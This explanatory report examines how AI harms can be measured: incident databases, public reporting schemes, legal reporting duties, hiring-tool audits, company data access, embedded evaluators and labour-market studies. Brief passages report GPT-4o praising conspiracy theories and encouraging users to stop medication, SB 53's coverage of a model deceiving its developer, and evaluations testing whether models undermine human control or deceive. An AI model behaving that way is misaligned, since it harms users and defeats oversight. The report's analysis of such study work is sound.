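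Abraham and colleagues compared the two sources from 2019 onwards. The AI Incident Database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the department recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Slow news coverage does not explain the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months raised it to 0.199 at most, and no shift produced a statistically significant result.

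They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". They intended the phases to help regulators choose a response, for instance monitoring a rare harm but auditing the companies behind a growing one. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Kappa was therefore

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

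or almost no agreement beyond chance.

The mismatch arises partly because the sources cover different events. The news-based data include some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, while companies must report minor collisions to the department that few newspapers would cover. Even so, a regulator with only the news-based data would have learned very little about when collisions rose or fell.

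Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was nearly flat, but incidents per million miles, calculated from the mileage reports, fell by 0.023 each month. This decline does not establish that the cars became safer, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate were constant, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. Journalists may also have lost interest in minor crashes as the cars became familiar, which would lower the reported rate without any change in safety.

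Abraham and colleagues conclude that automated rules are not enough and that panels of experts should interpret the data. As a demonstration, they used the database and their knowledge of the industry to identify three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo's cars in California in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is a weak test because they already knew the industry's history. They also acknowledge that these turning points reflect changes in the number of cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

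### Deepfakes and the missing denominator

Nobody records how many deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) exist. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and, as a substitute denominator, counted the stars (a kind of public bookmark) that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular deepfake tools. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months and adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake".

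The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted figures rose earlier, in March 2022, and stayed high until the data ended. The researchers still found a single lasting rise when they varied their assumptions, for instance by making stars lose half their weight after 6 or 12 months.

These checks show that the result does not depend on the details of the calculation, but they all use GitHub stars as a measure of use. If that measure is poor, every version will be wrong in the same way. Suppose incidents increased 20-fold, stars fivefold and deepfakes 40-fold. Incidents per star would quadruple, but incidents per deepfake would halve. Many deepfakes come from commercial apps that have no GitHub stars, and one downloaded tool can produce a single joke or thousands of frauds. Abraham and colleagues therefore describe their phases as patterns in reporting relative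 to the availability of tools, not as measures of risk.

They also report that deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, and that later international agreements and laws had no such effect. The evidence for the fall is weak because there were hardly any incidents at the time.

News outlets can easily turn a count into a stronger claim. In 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

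### Pooling reports to find a group at higher risk

Collections of news stories about all kinds of AI rarely contain enough cases to describe any one product. Dai and colleagues instead propose aggregated individual reporting, in which members of the public report their experiences with a particular system and analysts look for patterns as the reports arrive.

Users sometimes report harms informally, on social media. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it praising conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But that problem affected many users, and the posts about it were entertaining. Posts about a fault that affected only people who write in Welsh, for example, would probably never spread far enough for the company to notice.

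Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for such cases. It checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the users. Suppose that people with little English make up 10% of the health service's callers but 17.5% of those who report harm. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. They might be at higher risk, or they might simply be more willing to report. If analysts can assume that the group files at most b times as many reports per actual harm as callers in general, then

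risk in the group relative to the average ≥ over-representation / b

With b = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. With b = 2, the lower bound falls to 0.875 times the average, so the reports would not be evidence that the group's risk is above average.

The assumption about b has to come from outside the reports. In this example, people with little English may well report less often because the form is in English. If their risk were twice the average but they were half as likely to report harm, they would make up 10% of the reports, the same as their share of callers, and the test would miss the higher risk.

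Analysts also want to check for a pattern after each new report, without waiting for a fixed number. If they ran an ordinary 5% test every time, they would eventually raise a false alarm. One version of the method avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. The analysts start with an imaginary £1 for each group and bet that the next report will come from it. For callers with little English, a report from the group could multiply the money by 1.825 and any other report by 0.825. If the group's true share of reports is 17.5%, the average multiplier is

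0.175 × 1.825 + 0.825 × 0.825 = 1

so the analysts cannot expect to make money, and the chance that they ever turn £1 into £400 is at most one in 400. If they follow 20 groups and raise an alarm only at £400, the chance of any false alarm is at most 20/400, or 5%, however long they continue. If the group's true share were 30%, they would typically reach £400 after about 130 reports.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups by age and sex. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version used and how much over-representation it required. Those counts correspond to dates from February to April 2021, before published studies identified young men as the worst-affected group. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's performance,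 because the researchers already knew to examine myocarditis.

They also needed to know who had been vaccinated. The official figures gave age and sex separately, so they multiplied the two shares, assuming men made up the same proportion of every age group. A charity collecting reports about a chatbot might have no such figures, and even the developer might not know its users' ages or first languages. Shares of users can also be misleading, since a group that makes up 10% of users may account for 30% of conversations.

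The test compares each group with the average, so it would miss a harm that affected everyone equally. It can also flag a group that would have had more of the illness anyway, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate.

### What the law requires companies to report

Voluntary systems depend on people knowing they exist, so some laws require companies to report. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which sets a separate duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of the largest models. The FDA has long collected reports about medical devices.

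| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
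| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| FDA device reports | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if repeated | Usually 30 days for manufacturers |

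Article 73 requires the provider to investigate its own system, and to tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply, which will be in December 2027 at the earliest, according to EUR-Lex.

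All four duties would probably miss a small increase in a common illness. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave 50,000 additional people depression, one at a time, would not meet that definition. The FDA's threshold is much lower, because a manufacturer must report a serious injury that its device may have contributed to. But the rule covers only medical devices, which general-purpose chatbots usually are not, and someone still has to suspect that the device played a part.

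Article 73 requires a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that a malfunction caused a harm if, without it, the harm would not have happened or probably would not have happened. For illnesses that have many causes, this test is hard to pass. If a product multiplies the risk of an illness by r, the share of users' cases that would not have occurred without it is about

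(r − 1) / r

This share is more than half only if r is greater than 2. In the earlier depression example, r is 1.05 and the share is about 5%. Even for Vioxx, which had a relative risk of 1.92 in the APPROVe trial, the share is 48%. A company that judged each heart attack separately by this standard could have decided that none was reportable. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a report whenever a provider finds that serious harm has become more common among its users, even if the provider cannot tell which cases its system caused.

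The draft guidance also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. On a strict reading, this would exclude the hospital algorithm. But the guidance lists a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods as reportable, even if nothing malfunctioned. It says breaches of fundamental rights are reportable only if they are significant and large-scale, so Article 73 is better suited to finding widespread discrimination than widespread illness.

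### Could a drug-reaction scheme work for chatbots?

Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets doctors and patients report suspected reactions to medicines and problems with medical devices. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, propose adapting it to record mental health harms linked to AI. In their plan, clinicians would identify cases, the scheme would pool the reports, developers would use them to correct their models, and regulators would check that they had done so. They argue that clinicians currently see the patients but not the models, while developers see the conversations but lack clinical expertise.

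In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter similarly argues for extending product-safety schemes. Companies in Britain must report harmful incidents involving medicines and devices, but Reiter found no comparable duty for chatbots. Instead, volunteers collect stories on websites that most people have never heard of.

The proposal's main advantage is that doctors already use the scheme. A psychiatrist who sees a patient with a new delusion about a chatbot would know where to send a report, and several similar reports might reveal a dangerous update within weeks. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that clinicians routinely ask such patients which chatbot they use, for how long and how late at night, and whether they improve when they stop. This would help because doctors rarely report a cause they have not thought to ask about.

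However, a chatbot is harder to identify than a drug, because it may change overnight without the patient noticing, while a packet of tablets has a name, a dose and a batch number. Psychiatrists also have no agreed definition of "AI psychosis", which can refer to delusions, mania or an intense attachment to a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had such experiences to agree on a definition first. That would help researchers count cases, but a reporting scheme could start sooner if psychiatrists reported symptoms instead of a diagnosis.

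Clinicians and journalists are more likely to hear about dramatic cases, and nobody outside the companies knows how many people use chatbots intensively without harm. When drug regulators don't know how many people take a drug, they can use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of that drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for other drugs. This would work poorly for chatbots because a companion app attracts lonely people and a coding assistant attracts programmers, so the two would receive different kinds of reports even if neither harmed anyone.

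Health records could supply some of what the reports lack. Reiter describes a study by Olsen and colleagues that searched Danish psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots. It found 38 patients, fewer than 0.1% of the service's total, whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, for example by strengthening delusions. The records show how many patients there were but not how many used chatbots, and clinicians may not have asked, so the true share could be considerably higher. Some of the 38 patients might also have deteriorated without using chatbots.

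A Yellow Card scheme for chatbots would be worth setting up to detect severe and unusual harms. It would be far more useful if developers had to identify the chatbot version involved in each report and publish monthly usage figures by age and country. Even then, it would miss most harm that takes the form of a common illness such as depression.

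## Independent audits and access to company data

Auditors test an AI system or examine its records against stated criteria, so they can find problems that have gone unreported because nobody noticed them or suspected the system. Some audits need no help from the company, while others depend on data that only the company holds.

### Testing a system from outside

In a paired test, auditors give a system two inputs that differ in one detail and compare the results. For example, a charity that suspects a CV-screening tool favours men could submit 100 realistic CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

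| | Woman's version selected | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version selected | 38 | 12 |
| Man's version rejected | 2 | 48 |

The tool selected 50% of the men's versions and 40% of the women's, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. The name changed the result for 14 CVs, and in 12 of those the tool selected only the man's version. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

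To calculate a confidence interval, analysts use the logarithm of the ratio. For paired data its standard error is

√[(12 + 2) / (50 × 40)] = 0.084

The 95% interval is 0.8 multiplied and divided by e^(1.96 × 0.084), which gives 0.68 to 0.94. If the charity had used 100 CVs for the men and 100 different ones for the women, the same selection rates would give an interval of 0.59 to 1.09, which is consistent with no bias. Pairing helps because the two versions of a CV have the same qualifications.

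The charity should use many names, since a single name may also suggest an age or social class. Even then, the test shows only how the tool treats these CVs. Real applicants' CVs may differ, and an employer may set a different cut-off score or overrule the tool. A paired test also misses bias that depends on other details. For example, changing patients' recorded race would not have exposed the bias in the hospital algorithm, because the algorithm did not use race.

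Automated test accounts suit systems that respond to a user's history. Auditors might program two accounts to behave like 14-year-olds, have one of them linger on dieting videos, and record what the platform recommends to each. The comparison can show whether watching dieting videos leads the platform to recommend more extreme ones, but not how many teenagers see them, because real teenagers behave less predictably: they get bored, search for other things and borrow each other's phones. A platform may also detect the accounts and block them.

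Users can also donate their own data, for instance by exporting their chat history. Donated data come from real use, and researchers can ask the donors about their health or schoolwork. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) explains that chatbot auditors may need such donations because only the user and the company can see a chat, whereas outsiders can collect what a social network shows publicly. Donors may not be typical, though. If people in crisis were half as likely to donate as other users, the share of donors in crisis would be only about half the share among all users.

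### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor divides each sex or racial group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For tools that score applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. Unlike a paired test, the audit usually compares real applicants, whose qualifications may differ. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

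Few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices to applicants from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

One reason is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check such claims, so a missing audit may mean that an employer broke the law, that its tool is exempt, or that it has no tool.

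Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because applicants could use a low ratio in a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and a discrimination case could cost far more. Several auditors interviewed for a related study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withheld audits may help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8.

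Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Each audit contains many ratios, so this finding conflicts less with the earlier result than it appears to.

Many of the published ratios are also unreliable, because in 83% of the audits some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose that a tool selects 50 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.8, and that another 50 applicants do not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have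 been below 0.8 in the extreme case, and 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

The law also lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little real data. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which give every group a similar selection rate regardless of how the tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

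New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department.

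The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and is paying closer attention to algorithmic decisions.

Better enforcement will not fully solve the problem as long as employers decide whether the law covers them. The city could require every large employer to declare whether and how it uses automated hiring tools, and penalise false declarations. Inspectors would then know where to look for missing audits. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public archive, because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

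### What only companies and hosts know

Even a perfect audit of a hiring tool would not show how many employers use it. Hosts, the companies that run AI models for others, can see how much each customer uses the models. Companies that build applications on them know more about what people use the models for. Stein and Dunlop (2024) found in *Safe beyond sale* that outsiders had to rely on broad surveys and online activity to learn where models were in use.

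*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists data that governments could start by requesting. The table shows most of its proposals.

| Data | Usual source | Use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total use | Hosts | Measure how fast AI is spreading | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry and region | Hosts | Compare local economic outcomes with local AI use | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
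| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or CV screening | Application developers | Decide which uses regulators should examine first | May also be commercially sensitive |
| Anonymised chats, with users' consent | Application developers | Study over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy risks, and people who know they are sharing may not be typical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Companies that enforce rules on misuse | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures |

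User numbers, which incident reports lack, would let researchers calculate the rate of reported incidents per user. But none of these data show whether people became ill or lost their jobs, so Stein and colleagues recommend combining them with economic statistics and surveys of the people affected.

Companies already share some of this information. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 review by Tanjaya and Pratt for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, collected more than 70 examples of how organisations gather and document information on their models' effects. It sorted the practices into four kinds: sharing usage data, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. It found no established standards for this work. Two companies might therefore define an active user or a harmful conversation differently, and an assessor could not safely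 compare their figures.

### Article 40 and voluntary access

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get data from the largest platforms and search engines. To get internal data, they apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU or a company's response to one, and must publish their results free of charge.

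If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes. The platform can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative. Researchers who want only public data, such as posts and view counts, can ask the platform directly.

Because the Act counts societal harms as systemic risks, researchers can use this route to study them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But Article 40 applies to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

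Companies can withdraw access to their data when no law requires them to provide it. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, gives three examples. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. A study that follows a platform for several years should therefore have a second source of data.

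Voluntary sharing is quicker to arrange than legislation, and it can help regulators learn which data are worth demanding. However, Stein and colleagues warn that the companies that share most may not be typical. One model they suggest is the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require specific data from businesses.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

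Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

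A company's power to redact an audit can greatly limit the evidence that readers see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

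In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six staff will examine whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access.

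OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

None of the announced projects measures effects on users' health, learning or jobs. OpenAI's programme covers the alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended), their safeguards and the systems that monitor them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project that comes closest, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. That review covers how models behave in tests and does not measure how they affect users.

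The same kind of access could help measure societal harm. OpenAI uses a classifier to estimate how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An evaluator inside the company could measure the classifier's errors and publish a corrected estimate with an uncertainty interval, without releasing any conversations.

### Privacy, trade secrets and independence

Privacy is the best reason to limit access. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and political opinions, and they may be recognisable even without their names. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of private chats would limit political freedom. But most of the data in the table are totals, which reveal little about individuals if the groups are large enough. For more detailed questions, researchers can send their analysis to the company's server and receive only the results. Tools such as Clio, which summarises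 conversations, can also help protect privacy, though they have weaknesses.

Companies also object that usage data would help competitors. A list of which industries use a model most could interest a rival, but that is a stronger reason to delay publication than to withhold the data from a regulator. Stein and colleagues add that limited publication might increase competition, and that full confidentiality in other industries has created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. A regulator could publish broad figures after a delay and let approved researchers examine the details.

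Auditors' independence is harder to secure. New York's employers choose and pay their own auditors, who may worry about losing business if they report bad results. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will likewise pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators may see or report.

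A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Defenders of company-funded audits can argue that somebody has to pay and that few outsiders have the necessary expertise, but a regulator could collect a fee from every developer, assign the auditors and set the questions, including questions about effects on users. Until such a system exists, a large customer can negotiate its own terms. Before buying its advice chatbot, the health service could require the supplier to keep logs, record every change of model version and let an auditor the service chooses publish the results.

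## Natural experiments and population statistics

Auditors can use company data to count a chatbot's users, but payroll firms, tax offices and hospitals hold the records of who lost a job or fell ill. The people in those records were not randomly assigned to use AI. Researchers can still estimate its effects from natural experiments, in which some places, occupations or periods had more exposure than others for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. For example, when Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, researchers could compare Italian workers with workers in countries that still had it, although some Italians bypassed the block.

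Most natural experiments are messier than that, because AI usually arrives along with other changes.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

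Doctors may have come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully when it was off. The later patients may also have been younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. Suppose doctors find one in 40% of patients over 60 and 15% of younger patients. Age alone would then explain the fall in detection only if the share of patients over 60 dropped from 54% to 30%. The researchers would have noticed such a shift, and the fall remained after they adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for everything that differed between an autumn and a winter of the pandemic, such as which patients put off their appointments. The centres also carried out more colonoscopies after they introduced the AI, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more adenomas.

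The study would have been much more convincing if it had included centres that did not introduce AI, and had measured an outcome that the AI could not affect, such as how often doctors got the instrument to the far end of the bowel. If the detection rate at the centres without AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, AI would account for only about 2 of the 6 points. If doctors had also reached the far end of the bowel less often, haste would be a better explanation than lost skill. The study is a good reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but it does not give a good estimate of how much skill they lose.

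### Difference-in-differences

Adding a comparison group turns a before-and-after study into a difference-in-differences study. Suppose employment in jobs exposed to AI falls from 100 to 90 after a new system comes out, and employment in other jobs falls from 100 to 97.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Other jobs | 100 | 97 | −3 |
| Difference | | | −7 |

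Researchers use the other jobs to estimate what would have happened to the exposed jobs without the system. If the exposed jobs would also have lost 3, the system caused the remaining loss of 7. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can check that directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the system was introduced.

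Suppose that, over an earlier period of the same length, exposed jobs fell from 110 to 100 and other jobs from 103 to 100. The difference between the two changes was already −7 before the system existed. If that trend continued, the system had no effect.

An interest-rate shock is harder to detect. Suppose the two groups had moved together for years, and the central bank raised interest rates in the month the system came out. If most exposed jobs are in companies that depend on borrowed money, the exposed group might lose 10 jobs and the other group 3 from higher rates alone. The estimate would again be −7, and the check on earlier trends would not reveal the error.

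Workers who move between the groups cause a different error. If 3 people who cannot find exposed jobs take other jobs, exposed employment falls by 3 and other employment rises by 3. The estimated effect is the difference between these changes, −6, although nobody is out of work.

Researchers also need more than two groups to judge the uncertainty. A gap of −7 is weak evidence of an effect if the difference between the same groups often changes by 5 or 10 in an ordinary year.

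### Two studies of jobs and pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP and sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

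Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. They linked the answers to official records of each worker's pay and hours. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. These gaps existed before ChatGPT's release and hardly changed afterward, so someone with data only from 2024 might have wrongly attributed them to chatbots.

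| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month | About 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces |
| Latest outcomes | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Measure of exposure | What a language model could do in each occupation | Reported use by workers and encouragement by employers |
| Main comparison | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Users and non-users, or encouraging and other workplaces, in the same occupation |
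| Main result | Employment 19% below where it would have been | No effect on pay or hours larger than 2% |

Total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, so the 19% shortfall does not mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. The exposed occupations held about 57% of these workers at the start, and their decline cut the group's total employment by about 6%, but growth in other occupations made up most of that loss. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers into the most exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

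Some details fit AI better than other explanations. The researchers classified occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task for them, but did not fall in the same way where people mostly worked on the task with Claude. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has kept growing since.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on the data and the adjustments. When the most and least exposed fifths of occupations are compared, the relative decline is about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9 points. The adjustment might remove the effect of a separate problem, such as students learning less during the pandemic, or it might remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. A large official survey shows an even smaller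 gap for 2022 to 2024, of 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data for the same years. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but different ones for education, health and public administration. The payroll data come from ADP, whose clients are mostly larger firms, so they may miss young people who found similar work at small ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal.

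### How both results can hold

The Danish study's main result concerns the pay and hours of people who have jobs, while the American study's concerns how many young people get jobs. Pay barely changed in the American data either.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' employment had also declined in several exposed Danish occupations, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. They could rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43% of workplaces did so, so adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, so at least three-quarters of the fall had other causes.

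This doesn't rule out an effect on both adopters and non-adopters. Suppose that every employer in an exposed occupation hires 10% fewer graduates, whether or not it uses chatbots, and that employers elsewhere hire as many as before. The American study's method, which compares occupations, would show a 10% decline, while the Danish study's method, which compares workplaces within an occupation, would show none. Higher interest rates could cause this, and so could AI if employers stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people later.

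Humlum and Vestergaard recognise this problem, which economists call the missing intercept, but argue that such effects were small. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. Neither argument is strong for people starting their careers. Young workers held only about 8% of the jobs, so the total could stay steady while their share shrank, and a survey of employees would miss graduates whom nobody hired.

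The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since. The study is good evidence that employers who had adopted chatbots by then were not replacing many staff with them, but it cannot show what happened in 2025 or 2026.

### Interest rates and earlier recessions

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that rising US interest rates are a more plausible cause of young workers' difficulties than AI. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026), and ChatGPT appeared in the middle of this period. Advertisements for the jobs most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT, and then fell sharply. Both economists work at Google, which sells AI, but their evidence can be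 judged independently of who employs them.

They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 has workers at only three of its four ages and is 25% smaller. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel, which fits this explanation.

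A Swedish study published on ProMarket used a similar gap in timing. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, so if higher rates caused the fall in job advertisements, it should have begun before the release. The study found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. They partly conceded the point about timing. When they controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they now attribute earlier declines at least partly to other causes.

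In their latest data, adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity leaves the relative decline almost unchanged, at 17.8 points instead of 17.9. This evidence against interest rates as the cause is weaker than it looks, because the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss how the 2022 rises affected software companies. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is a better argument against that explanation.

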